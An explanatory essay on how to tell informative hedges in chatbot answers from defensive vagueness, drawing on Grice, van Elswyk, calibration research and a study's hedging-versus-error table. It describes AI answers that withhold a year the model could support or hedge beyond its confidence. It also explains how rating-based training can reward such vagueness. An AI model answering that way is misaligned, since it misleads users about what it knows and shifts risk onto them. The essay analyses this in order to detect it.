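# Telling informative uncertainty from defensive vagueness in AI answers

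## What hedges, vague answers and disclaimers are, and four tests of a useful one

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, qualify many of their answers. They write "probably" or "I think", give a decade when the user asked for a year, and add that an AI can make mistakes. Linguists have studied such wording in human speech and writing since the early 1970s, mostly calling it hedging. It can help a listener judge how far to rely on a statement, but some of it mainly protects the speaker. The difference matters to chatbot users because, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out, people increasingly turn to these systems for facts they lack the background to check.

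Suppose a user is ordering a plaque for a footbridge in her town, and asks a chatbot in what year the bridge opened. (The bridge and both answers are invented.) She might get this:

> The footbridge opened in 1974, I think. I am sure of the decade but not the year, because I may be confusing the opening with the start of construction. I'd check the council's minutes before having the date engraved.

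Or she might get this, at about the same length:

> The footbridge probably opened at some point in the 1970s, although accounts may vary and historical dates can be complex. As an AI, I can make mistakes, so please verify any important information with a reliable source.

She learns from the 1974 answer which part is doubtful, why, and where to look before she pays the engraver. She cannot tell from the 1970s answer whether the model had a particular year to offer, or which "accounts" vary. But if the bridge turns out to date from 1969, nobody could easily blame the model for that answer.

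The 1974 answer contains an informative hedge, because the reader learns from it how likely the answer is to be wrong, or where and why it may be. The 1970s answer looks like defensive vagueness, which is hedging, imprecision or disclaimers that reduce the speaker's exposure to blame without informing the reader about the risk of error. This definition is based on effects, so it requires no view about whether a language model wants to avoid blame, or wants anything.

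### Weakening the force of a claim, and weakening the claim

A hedge is wording that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. The philosopher van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, explains this in terms of knowledge. Someone who says flatly that a bridge opened in 1974 signals that she knows it. If she adds "I think", she replaces that signal with a weaker one, but the claim stays the same, so if the bridge opened in 1975, "in 1974, I think" is just as wrong as "in 1974".

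Van Elswyk separates words like "sorta" and "kinda" from hedges, because they weaken a statement by blurring its content. According to *Hedging*, an introduction from the German university Viadrina, the linguist George Lakoff used the term more loosely in 1972, for words that make a category fuzzier or less fuzzy, as in "a penguin is sort of a bird". Ten years later Prince, Frader and Bosk, who were studying how physicians talk to one another, distinguished two kinds. Approximators blur the content, as in "his feet were sort of blue", while shields leave the content alone and lower the speaker's commitment to it, as in "I think his feet were blue". Shields correspond to hedges in van Elswyk's sense, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea of modulated commitment to language models.

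Another linguist, Skelton, objected that this division holds up only in the abstract, not in actual use. He has a point about conversation, where "around 1974" can both express doubt and make the claim less precise. But the division matters when marking answers right or wrong. If the bridge opened in 1976, the claim behind "probably in 1974" is false, while "in the 1970s" is true.

"In the 1970s" is a less specific answer: it weakens the claim itself. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, illustrate why that can be the better choice. They imagine a model whose replies about Albert Einstein's date of birth disagree on the day and month but always fall in 1879. The answer "1879" keeps what the replies have in common. "Probably March 10, 1879" is a poorer report of the same state of knowledge, since the reader cannot tell whether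 the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. (The right date is March 14.)

The same researchers measure how much information a less specific answer loses. Their scale starts from a span of 1,000 years. A correct answer earns the logarithm of the factor by which it narrows that span, divided by the same logarithm for an exact day. An exact day scores 1, and by that formula a year scores about 0.54 and a decade about 0.36. A decade is still informative, so a less specific answer is not in itself a sign of evasion. It is evasive when the model could have supported the year but gave only the decade.

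### Standing disclaimers

The last sentence of the 1970s answer is a standing disclaimer, not a hedge or a less specific claim. A standing disclaimer is a caution that accompanies answers of a certain kind whatever their content, so the sentence would still fit if the answer were about a recipe instead of a bridge. Van Elswyk discusses a similar preface that people use, "don't hold me to this, but". A speaker who uses it tries to limit her responsibility but gives no sign of whether she knows, believes or guesses what follows, so he does not count it as a hedge.

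*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models said they could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis when interpreting hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. GPT-4o, now an old model, included this disclaimer in 96.9% of its responses, compared with 76.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 60.0% for Claude. A parent who sees the same disclaimer on 97 out of 100 answers can't use it to tell which ones are bad.

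A disclaimer that appears less often could in principle be more useful, if it appeared mostly on dangerous answers. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) put ten invented eye complaints to each model five times and checked whether the complaints that drew more disclaimers also drew more potentially harmful answers. For DeepSeek R1, which gave potentially harmful answers 38% of the time, they found almost no linear relation. Ten complaints are too few to settle the question, but the result doesn't support treating the disclaimer as a sign of danger.

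A standing disclaimer can still be useful. "Show this X-ray to your child's medical team" is sound advice, and it helps a parent who had not thought of it. But it helps her only once, and it applies equally to the model's best and worst answers. More general warnings are even less useful. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When respondents highlighted the parts of sample notices that they liked or disliked, general warnings about mistakes did badly, and guidance to check the results did better.

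### The four tests

Four tests can help to separate an informative hedge from defensive vagueness:

- The error test: answers with the hedge turn out wrong more often than answers without it.
- The absence test: the hedge disappears when the model is confident.
- The source test: the reader can see from the wording what is in doubt, or why.
- The decision test: a sensible reader would do something different because of the hedge.

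The four tests are a proposed set drawn from several literatures, and no published standard contains them. The error test comes from the study of confidence judgements. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) apply a version of it in *Wrong with Confidence*, reasoning that a useful hedge should appear more often on errors. In their data, hedges appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The ratio of these rates, called a likelihood ratio, is about 2.2, meaning that hedges appeared about 2.2 times as often on wrong answers as on right ones.

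The absence test draws most on research into faithful hedging, which means hedging whose strength matches the model's confidence in that particular claim. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that AI developers should aim for this. It also argues that a model should be able to trace its uncertainty to a cause, such as an ambiguous question or a missing fact, and the source test is based on this idea. The decision test is an everyday form of what decision theory calls the value of information, the expected gain from making a choice with a piece of information rather than without it.

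### Calibration and discrimination

Applying the error test with numbers requires two terms that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right. Ulmer and colleagues give the usual definition, under which answers given with a confidence of 0.45 should be correct in about 45 cases out of 100. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

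Yona and colleagues give an example of a model with perfect calibration but no discrimination. The model attaches "60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Because right and wrong answers carry the same label, a user can learn the model's average accuracy from it but not which answers are more likely to be right.

A second model also gets 60 out of 100 questions right. It marks 50 answers "90% sure", of which 45 are right, and the other 50 "30% sure", of which 15 are right. This model is just as well calibrated as the first, but its labels help readers spot likely errors, because 35 of its 40 wrong answers are marked "30% sure".

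Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The model that gives the same label to every answer scores 0.5, since every pair is a tie. The model with two labels scores 0.81.

A model can also have good discrimination but poor calibration. If the second model wrote "99% sure" instead of 90% and "95% sure" instead of 30%, its AUROC would still be 0.81, but its stated confidence would be badly inflated. A user who kept a record of its answers could still learn to distrust the ones marked 95%, while a new user would take both labels to mean near certainty.

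The same reasoning applies to hedges in words. A model that puts "probably" in front of everything is like one that always attaches "60% sure". A model's candor depends on whether it hedges the answers that need hedging, so the number of hedges is a poor measure of it.

### Intrinsic confidence

The absence test calls for some measure of confidence that does not depend on the wording under examination. Researchers call it intrinsic confidence: how firmly a model holds an answer. They usually estimate it by asking the same question again and again and counting how often the replies conflict. Yona and colleagues define it for an answer *A* as

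confidence in *A* = 1 − (replies that contradict *A*) ÷ (all replies).

Suppose someone asks the model the footbridge question in 20 fresh conversations. Thirteen replies give 1974, four give 1972, two give 1975, and one gives only "the 1970s". Six replies contradict 1974, so the model's intrinsic confidence in that year is 1 − 6/20, or 0.70. The reply "the 1970s" doesn't count against 1974 because the two are compatible. No reply contradicts the decade, so the model's intrinsic confidence in "the 1970s" is 1.0.

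The answer "I am sure of the decade but not of the year" matches these figures. "Probably opened at some point in the 1970s" hedges the decade, on which all 20 replies agree, and omits the year in which the model had 70% confidence. Ellinger and Groh use much the same procedure to decide how specific a model should be. They take 20 replies and keep the most specific detail that at least 16 of them share. By that rule the model should answer "the 1970s", without the "probably".

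Intrinsic confidence describes the model, so a model can be confident about the year the bridge opened and still be wrong. Ellinger and Groh warn that models can reproduce a false association confidently and consistently. If the model learned the wrong year from its training data, all 20 replies may agree on it, and the model will then pass the absence test by answering without a hedge. Many such errors would lower its result on the error test. The two tests are worth keeping separate because the absence test compares the hedge with the model's own state, while the error test compares it with the facts.

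### What a single answer can show

A reader can apply the source and decision tests to a single answer. The woman with the plaque can see that the 1974 answer mentions a possible confusion between two dates and gives her a reason to read the council's minutes before she orders the engraving, while the 1970s answer does neither. She can see this without knowing when the bridge opened, although she has to take the stated reason on trust.

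The error and absence tests need many answers, or the same question asked many times. If the bridge did open in 1974, the "I think" in the 1974 answer was attached to a correct claim. That doesn't count against the hedge, because a model with 70% confidence should be right seven times in ten. Only comparing many hedged answers with many unhedged ones can show whether the hedged ones are wrong more often.

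The reader can't settle this by studying the words more closely either, because the same words are not always a hedge. Van Elswyk notes that "I think" weakens a reply to "which dog did it?" but gives the information requested in reply to "which dog do you think did it?" Hedge words also vary in strength. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, human speakers and readers use "possible" for anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

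Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge word, they averaged a model's intrinsic confidence across the sentences in which it used the word, then tried to predict its confidence in new sentences with the same word. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models when the new sentences answered questions from the same set, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they answered questions from a different set. Every model had a larger error on a different set. A user who has learned how much confidence "likely" reflects in a model's answers about history may be misled by the word in its answers about medicine.

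Hedging is easier to investigate in AI answers than in people. Someone who knows a thing also thinks it, so a person who knows the year and says "1974, I think" has said nothing false. Van Elswyk observes that such a speaker is very hard to catch, because she can always reply that she felt unsure and wanted to be open about it. An investigator cannot ask her the question 20 times and have her forget each time that she has already answered, but can do this with a language model.

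It also means that even the 1970s answer might be partly useful. It appears to fail the source and decision tests, which is good reason for suspicion. But suppose someone checked a thousand of the model's answers and found that "accounts may vary" appeared almost only where the model's replies conflicted, and that half of the answers containing it were wrong. A reader who knew that record could learn something from this clumsy phrase.

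## Why speakers hedge, for the listener's sake and for their own

A reader who asks for a year and gets "in the 1970s" has to work out why the answer isn't more precise. People often face this problem in conversation, and in *Logic and Conversation* the philosopher Grice (1975) described how they solve it. He treated talk as a joint activity with a purpose, like mending a car together. He proposed that speakers normally follow a cooperative principle by contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that stage.

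He broke the principle down into maxims, and two groups of them bear directly on hedging:

- Quantity: be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or anything for which you lack adequate evidence.

The remaining maxims concern relevance and clarity. Grice illustrates Quantity with someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. In conversation, speakers often know less than the listener needs. If a speaker has good evidence only for the decade in which something happened, he can't tell a listener the year she needs without breaking the maxim of Quality. He can instead hedge or give a less specific answer.

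### Ignorance, reluctance and the missing detail

Grice's example of such a conflict is a conversation about a holiday. Two people are planning a route through France, and both know that one of them would like to see a friend if the detour isn't too long. She asks where the friend lives, and her companion says, "Somewhere in the South of France." He doesn't say that he has forgotten the town or never knew it, but she can work it out:

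1. The answer is less informative than she needs, since nobody can plan a detour to "somewhere in the South".
2. Her companion has given no sign that he is unwilling to help.
3. To help more, he would have had to name a town. If he has no good evidence for any particular town, naming one would break the maxim of Quality, which explains why he did not.
4. So he doesn't know which town it is.

Grice calls such a conclusion a conversational implicature, which the speaker conveys through what he says without stating it.

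The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion when the listener knows that the speaker is well informed. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher is willing to cooperate, since he wrote the letter, and he must know the pupil's ability, since he taught him. The reader therefore concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to write it down.

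A chatbot user is sometimes in the position of the person reading the letter. If the woman with the plaque pastes the council's minutes into the conversation, including the opening date, and the model still replies "at some point in the 1970s", lack of information is a poor explanation for the vagueness. More often she is in the position of the holiday planner. She can't see what the model could have said, so she will assume it had no year to give. In the invented footbridge case she would be wrong, because 13 of the model's 20 replies gave 1974.

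Defensive vagueness can therefore mislead as well as frustrate. Grice distinguishes flouting a maxim, which is so blatant that listeners look for a hidden message, from breaking one quietly, which is liable to mislead. The teacher flouts the maxim of Quantity, but an evasive answer breaks it quietly, so the reader mistakes evasion for honest ignorance. Someone who says "my lips are sealed" also gives less information than the listener wants, but Grice counts that as opting out, and it misleads nobody. By the same reasoning, a model that openly declines to estimate a dose is less misleading than one that gives a far wider range than its evidence requires.

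A speaker can also cancel one of Grice's implicatures by adding a few words. "In the 1970s" on its own suggests that the model can't offer a specific year, and adding "and 1974 is my best guess" prevents that inference.

### Caveats without a point

Grice was less sure about the maxim against giving too much information. In his example, a listener asks only whether something is true, and the speaker replies that it is, that it is certain, and that the evidence is such and such. If the extra assurance seems unplanned, she may start to doubt that the speaker is as certain as he says. If it seems deliberate, she may conclude that the matter is controversial.

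His speaker offers too much reassurance, but too much caution should have a similar effect. Suppose all 20 replies about the footbridge give 1974, and the model still adds "although accounts may vary". A reader who assumes the phrase is there for a reason will conclude that somebody disputes the date, and she may spend an afternoon in the archive looking for a conflicting account that doesn't exist.

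Grice gave two reasons for doubting that we need a maxim against giving too much information. Surplus information might only waste time, without breaking the cooperative principle, and the maxim of relevance may already account for any harm, since listeners look for the relevance of whatever a speaker adds. Whichever maxim explains the harm, a needless caveat leads the reader to look for a doubt that doesn't exist.

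Both explanations assume that she expects the caveat to have a point. After seeing "accounts may vary" under every historical answer, she will probably stop expecting one, and then she may overlook the caveat on the one date that historians dispute.

### What a hedge signals, and who answers for it

Grice explains how listeners interpret a missing detail, but he has less to say about "I think" and "probably", which leave the detail in place. Van Elswyk asks what hedges like these are for, meaning which of their past benefits explains why people still use them. He argues that both speakers and listeners must benefit. If listeners gained nothing from hedges, they would stop responding to them, and speakers would then have no reason to hedge.

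Van Elswyk explains the benefit of hedging by imagining a language without hedges. Since a plain statement signals knowledge, a speaker who has only a fair idea of the answer would have to either keep quiet, which deprives the listener of useful evidence, or speak as if she knew, which deceives the listener. A hedge lets her share the information while warning of what van Elswyk calls positional risk, the risk of relying on someone whose grounds fall short of knowledge.

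A speaker can also escape the dilemma by giving a less specific answer. If she knows the decade but not the year, she can state the decade without deceiving anyone. But many questions don't have a less specific answer. If someone asks whether the footbridge is older than the school, and she has only a well-founded suspicion, she can't share it without a hedge.

From there van Elswyk's account goes step by step:

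1. A plain statement signals knowledge. "The bridge opened in 1974" invites the question "How do you know?"
2. A hedge overrides that signal with a weaker one. "Probably" signals only that the speaker's evidence makes the date probable.
3. A social norm requires speakers to be in the position they signal. Someone who says "probably" doesn't have to know the date, but she does need evidence that makes it probable, and the fair question becomes "Why is that probable?"
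4. On the speaker's word alone, the listener may adopt a belief as strong as the one signalled, or a weaker one, but nothing stronger.
5. If the listener passes the claim on in a stronger form, she has to answer for the difference herself.

A hedge can also signal somebody else's position rather than the speaker's own evidence, as van Elswyk adds in *Hedging in discourse*. For example, someone who writes "The bridge allegedly opened in 1974" attributes the claim to another source without naming it.

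In the fifth step, responsibility for a claim can shift to the user. Suppose a chatbot says that a bridge "possibly" opened in 1974, and the user tells the engraver "1974" without qualification. If the engraver asks how she knows, she can't cite the chatbot, because it offered the date only as a possibility. She could have cited it if it had stated the year without a hedge. Holding her responsible is fair when the hedge is accurate, because she presented a possibility as a fact. It is less fair if the model could have supported the unhedged statement, because the unnecessary hedge shifted the risk to her.

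A hedge protects against only some of the risks of making a claim. Van Elswyk distinguishes positional risk from the risk that a speaker is bad at judging what her evidence supports. An honest but incompetent speaker will say "I know" about things she has muddled, and a model that has learned a false date is in the same position.

### Hedging to protect a reputation

In a 2015 book, the linguist McCready argues instead that speakers hedge to protect their reputations. On this view, listeners keep something like a record of which of a speaker's claims were true, false or undetermined, and they judge the speaker's reliability by the share that proved true. Speakers hedge to try to keep a claim off that record. As van Elswyk describes the view, a speaker who says "it's cold outside, I suspect" gets no credit if it is cold and no blame if it is warm.

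Van Elswyk accepts that people hedge to protect their reputations, but denies that this could explain why hedging exists. Listeners gain nothing when a speaker declines to stake her reputation on a claim. They also know from their own experience that she may be unsure, or may be deceiving them and want cover. Van Elswyk concludes that if hedges only protected reputations, deception would be a likely explanation for them, and a hedged statement would give listeners no reason to believe it.

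He makes a similar argument, with a milder conclusion, against the idea that hedges exist to reduce responsibility. A listener who can't hold the speaker to account loses his main recourse if her claim is false, and has some reason to suspect her of dodging. Her statement might still have a little value as evidence.

Van Elswyk adds that "probably" and "I think", which are about evidence and belief, would be odd words to choose if speakers hedged only to avoid blame. English already has phrases that only protect a speaker's reputation, such as "you didn't hear this from me" and "this is off the record".

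His argument is strong against a hedge that only protects the speaker, but weaker against McCready's full theory, in which listeners also benefit. Collins and Hahn (2019), in *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, explain that McCready starts from a conflict between two duties. Cooperative speakers have to share relevant information even when they aren't certain of it, but some of it will be false, and each false claim lowers their standing until, if it falls far enough, nobody listens to them. Hedges are supposed to stop honest mistakes from ending the relationship, which helps a listener who wants to keep hearing from people who are usually right. But this doesn't help her judge a particular claim. For that, she needs the kind of hedge van Elswyk describes.

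Collins and Hahn ran six experiments on whether hedging protects a speaker's reputation. Participants rated the reliability of speakers who made claims that seemed unlikely to be true, some plainly and some with a hedge such as "I suspect" or the double hedge "I might be wrong, but I think". In some cases participants also learned whether the claim was true. Unlikely claims lowered the ratings whether or not the speaker had hedged, and the researchers found no clear evidence that hedging made the drop smaller.

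Van Elswyk cites contrary research by Tenney and colleagues, who found in 2007 that people thought a speaker who had been wrong was more believable if she had sounded hesitant than if she had sounded confident. So the protection may depend on the circumstances, and speakers can't count on it. Hedging may also help someone answer a formal complaint, even if their reputation has suffered, because they can point out that they said they weren't sure.

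### Why under-claiming is cheap

Van Elswyk calls a hedge strategic when it serves the speaker to hedge but would serve the listener better if she didn't, or if she hedged differently. She may expect a hostile audience and want to have less to defend. Or she may want to be polite: asked a political question by someone who bristles at views he regards as liberal, she may present a firm opinion as a tentative one. (He sets aside people who hedge because others would punish them for speaking with authority. They pay a real price for it.)

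The norm in van Elswyk's third step does little to prevent any of this. It forbids a speaker to signal a stronger position than she has, as when someone who is only guessing states a date flatly, but it lets her signal a weaker one. Someone who knows the year can therefore say "1974, I think", which is hard to catch. The words are true, but they can mislead in the way Grice described, because a listener who hears "I think" will usually infer that the speaker doesn't know. And because people normally hedge to be open about their doubts, listeners can mistake a strategic hedge for a useful one.

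The listener loses information when a speaker hedges more than the evidence warrants. Suppose a model's evidence would justify 95% confidence that a bridge opened in 1974, but it writes that the bridge "possibly" opened that year. A reader who takes the answer at its word may treat 1974 as no more than a possibility. If the model had written "probably", she could have put the chance above one half, and if it had stated the date plainly, she could have believed it. Now she has to either check a date that hardly needs checking or act with more confidence than the answer gave her.

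The listener could recover some of the loss if she knew the speaker well. Van Elswyk allows that a listener who has learned that an acquaintance says "probably" even about things he knows may take that habit into account and believe him outright. A user with a long record of one model's answers could do the same.

### Does a missing hedge mean anything?

All of this assumes that a plain statement signals knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, deny it. They argue that people can properly state things flatly on quite modest evidence, and they collect everyday examples:

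- Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food for dinner. When someone asks what John is bringing, he says, "He'll bring Indian."
- Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. "It'll be Claire" is a natural answer to "Who do you think is going to win?", although her chance is one in four.
- A contestant who has admitted that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began has to guess, and says, "The war started in 1760." (It began in 1756.)

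They also point to how people ask for statements and report them. People often ask "What do you think will happen in the race?" to get an answer like "Joe will win". Someone who hears Liam flatly predict that John is bringing Indian will say afterwards that Liam thinks so, but would hardly say that Liam is certain.

Mandelkern and Dorst describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A speaker who cared only about accuracy could say that John will bring something for dinner, which is safe but useless. Most people accept some risk of error to give a useful answer. How much they accept depends on the setting. A shopper looking for the butternut squash wants a helpful pointer, while a witness under oath should not say whatever she happens to think.

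If they are right, a reader can't treat an unhedged answer as a sign of knowledge. A model might flatly state the answer it considers most likely, as Jill does with Claire in the lottery example, even when that answer is more likely wrong than right. The absence test checks that a hedge disappears when the model is confident, so a second test would be needed to check that the hedge is present when the model isn't.

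*Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* uses experimental evidence to defend a stricter view, that people should assert only what they know. In 2018 Kneer had reported that participants tended to think speakers should make certain statements that were in fact false. The paper reports that follow-up studies found a flaw in that design, and that once it was removed, participants again treated truth as essential. This helps the stricter view, though a rule against false statements is weaker than a rule against statements the speaker doesn't know to be true. Mandelkern and Dorst could also reply that the standard was strict in those settings and is looser in others.

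The dispute affects what listeners can infer from a plain statement more than what they can infer from a hedge. Mandelkern and Dorst agree that "I think John will bring Indian" suggests that the speaker doesn't know. When a speaker chooses "think" though "know" was available, listeners can infer that "know" would have been false, whereas a plain statement doesn't prompt that comparison. In their example, someone who urgently needs to deposit a check asks whether the bank is open. A speaker who isn't sure should say "I think it's open", because the listener needs to hear about the doubt. Both sides can therefore accept that a hedge should lower a listener's confidence, but they disagree about how confident the listener should be without one.

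Variation between settings is awkward for chatbots because they often can't tell what an answer is for unless the user explains or they ask. Two people may ask about the footbridge in exactly the same words, one for a pub quiz and the other for an engraved plaque. A friend would usually know the purpose, but a chatbot may not, and an unhedged answer at 70% confidence may be good enough for the quiz but not for the plaque.

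### A speaker with no reputation to protect

A person who hedges strategically is protecting something of her own. It is much less clear that a language model has anything to protect. It can't lose a job or be embarrassed in front of friends, and in a new conversation it may have no record of its earlier mistakes. AI answers might contain no defensive vagueness at all if it required a speaker with a motive.

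The company behind the model risks bad press over errors, lawsuits from people who acted on bad advice, and the loss of users. Because it controls the model's training and instructions, these risks can shape the wording of an answer even if the model itself faces none of them. But the company sets its policies before anyone asks a question, when it can predict that some questions will be about medicine far more easily than it can predict which answers will be wrong. This kind of caution is therefore likely to depend more on an answer's topic than on its chance of error.

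The hip X-ray results fit that expectation. Three companies' models added medical disclaimers to most of their responses, though at very different rates. The gaps suggest that the companies made different choices in building their models. They can't show whether fear of liability motivated any of those choices, since a company might add the same disclaimer out of concern for patients.

Habits learned in training could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, in which honest and strategic hedges look alike. A model can learn that historical writing often contains "accounts may vary" without learning to reserve the phrase for disputed dates. Developers then adjust the model using judgements, from people or other models, about which of several replies is best. If the judges can't check a date but penalise plain mistakes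 they happen to notice, vague replies will tend to win, and training will make them more common. If the judges prefer a confident tone, training would instead remove hedges that readers need. Which of these happens depends on the judges and their instructions.

Van Elswyk's idea of function fits this case better than motive does, because it doesn't require intention. Under his definition, which is broad enough to cover artifacts as well as organisms, a thing has a function if earlier examples of it brought a benefit that explains why it still exists. If caveats persist in a model's answers because earlier caveats won higher ratings, then their function is to win ratings, whether or not they inform anyone.

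The harder problem is keeping a model's hedges reliable. Van Elswyk compares human speech with the roar of a red deer stag, which communicates dominance. Bigger stags roar louder, so the signal is reliable by itself. Human sentences have no such physical link to the truth, and he thinks social norms make speech reliable instead. People come to value following the norms, and face blame and a damaged reputation when they break them. A user's annoyance with a misleading "probably" doesn't affect the model unless a developer collects the complaint and trains on it. Faithful hedging would be more like the roar, because the strength of the wording would depend on the model's own confidence, but somebody has to build that link and check that it holds.

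Grice wondered why listeners are entitled to assume that speakers are cooperating. He hoped to show that cooperating is reasonable for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation. He also gave what he called a dull answer, that people learn to talk this way as children and keep the habit. For a language model, the dull answer may be the only one available, and users can tell whether a particular model has the habit only from its track record.

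## Testing whether hedged answers are wrong more often

Anyone with a list of questions and a reliable answer key can build a track record for a model's hedges. The error test compares how often hedged and unhedged answers turn out wrong, and it takes five steps:

1. Put the questions to the model as an ordinary user would. Don't ask how sure it is, because that can change the wording.
2. Set aside replies that give no answer, such as refusals and requests for more information.
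3. Code each remaining answer as hedged or unhedged before consulting the answer key, so that knowing an answer is wrong can't affect how its wording reads.
4. Mark each answer right or wrong.
5. Count the answers in a table with rows for hedged and unhedged and columns for wrong and right.

Sadi and colleagues collected the data for such a table from five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They took 142 factual questions from existing tests and asked each one twice, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave the models no other instruction except to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged some hedging.

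Of the 1,420 replies, 251 gave no answer. The percentages that the researchers report for the other 1,169 correspond to these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| Unhedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

### From the table to a likelihood ratio

Hedges appeared on 128 of the 518 wrong answers (24.7%) and 72 of the 651 right ones (11.1%), which gives the likelihood ratio of about 2.2 reported earlier. No hedge appeared on 75.3% of wrong answers and 88.9% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.85, so an unhedged answer is only slightly less likely than average to be wrong.

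Bayes' rule turns these ratios into error rates. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for each right one:

odds of error given the wording = overall odds of error × likelihood ratio of the wording

Overall, 44.3% of the answers were wrong, which makes the odds 518 ÷ 651, or 0.796. With less rounding in the likelihood ratios, the calculation runs:

- Hedged: 0.796 × 2.234 = 1.778, and 1.778 ÷ 2.778 gives an error rate of 64.0%.
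- Unhedged: 0.796 × 0.846 = 0.673, and 0.673 ÷ 1.673 gives an error rate of 40.2%.

The rows of the table also give both figures directly, as 128 out of 200 and 390 out of 969. Bayes' rule becomes useful when the overall error rate changes. Suppose a better model gets 5% of a user's questions wrong, and its hedges have the same likelihood ratio. A hedge then raises the chance of error to 10.5%, and the lack of one lowers it to 4.3%. The ratio may change, though. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a given hedge word shifts between sets of questions, so building a new table for a new subject is safer.

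A likelihood ratio of 2.2 is a real but weak signal. A user who checked only the hedged answers would find 128 errors in 200 checks and miss the other 390. The AUROC accounts for those misses. For a signal with only two values, it equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the hedging rates for wrong and correct answers, which here is 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) ÷ 2, or 0.57.

Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 because they also separated answers with emphatic wording, such as "definitely", from other unhedged answers. This should have raised the figure if emphasis were a sign of accuracy, so the small drop suggests that emphatic wording was, if anything, slightly more common in wrong answers.

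### Replies that give no answer

Requests for clarification can badly distort the table, because they often sound hedged. The two raters in this study at first marked many replies like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as wrong answers, although their rules put such replies in a separate category. They made the same mistake on all 19 such replies that both of them scored, so their high agreement hid it. Before the analysis, the researchers reviewed 468 replies that contained refusal or clarification language and moved 247 of them out of the table. Replies that asked for more detail but also offered an answer stayed in.

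If all 247 replies had stayed in the table as hedged wrong answers, hedges would have appeared on 49% of wrong answers, and the likelihood ratio would have doubled to about 4.4. Hedges would have looked much more informative because of replies that were clearly not answers.

Leaving such replies out, however, lets a model lower its error rate by declining hard questions. An evaluator should therefore report the table together with the share of questions answered. In this study the models answered 98.3% of the complete questions and 66.3% of the incomplete ones.

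When the models answered an incomplete question, they were guessing what it was about, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% versus 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

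### Agreeing on what counts as a hedge

Classifying hedges is harder than marking answers right or wrong. Both raters scored a sample of the replies, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.853 for whether an answer was right but only 0.498 for how it was worded. After the raters reread their definitions and scored the wording again, as their protocol allowed, kappa was 1.0 on 359 replies.

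Such a jump shows that two people can apply the definitions the same way after rereading them together, though a third person might apply them differently. But the conclusions don't depend on which of the two raters' ratings are used.

The result depends on how hedges are defined. "I think" and "might" counted as hedges, while "likely" and "generally" went into a middle category with plain statements, so the unhedged row of the table includes some answers that many readers would call hedged. A longer list of hedges would change both hedging rates. Evaluators should write down their list, try it on a practice batch and settle the borderline phrases before they score the answers used in the test.

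### Why calibration is not enough

Developers have often tried to calibrate models' stated confidence. Yona and colleagues used a simulation to show that good calibration can do little to help someone avoid errors.

Researchers simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. The researchers then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so any remaining difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones had to come from the overlap. The adjusted scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.71.

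Suppose the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the developer raises the threshold until wrong answers fall from 25% of all questions to 5%. For every 1,000 questions, the model started with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. Reaching the target means discarding 52% of the right answers, leaving 360 right answers, 50 wrong ones and 590 unanswered questions. About 12% of the answers the user receives are still wrong, because the 5% target is a share of all questions, including unanswered ones.

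A better signal reduces the loss, but slowly. With an AUROC of 0.85, meeting the same target still means losing about 28% of the right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, confidence signals for factual questions mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, one of the best known, takes several replies to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

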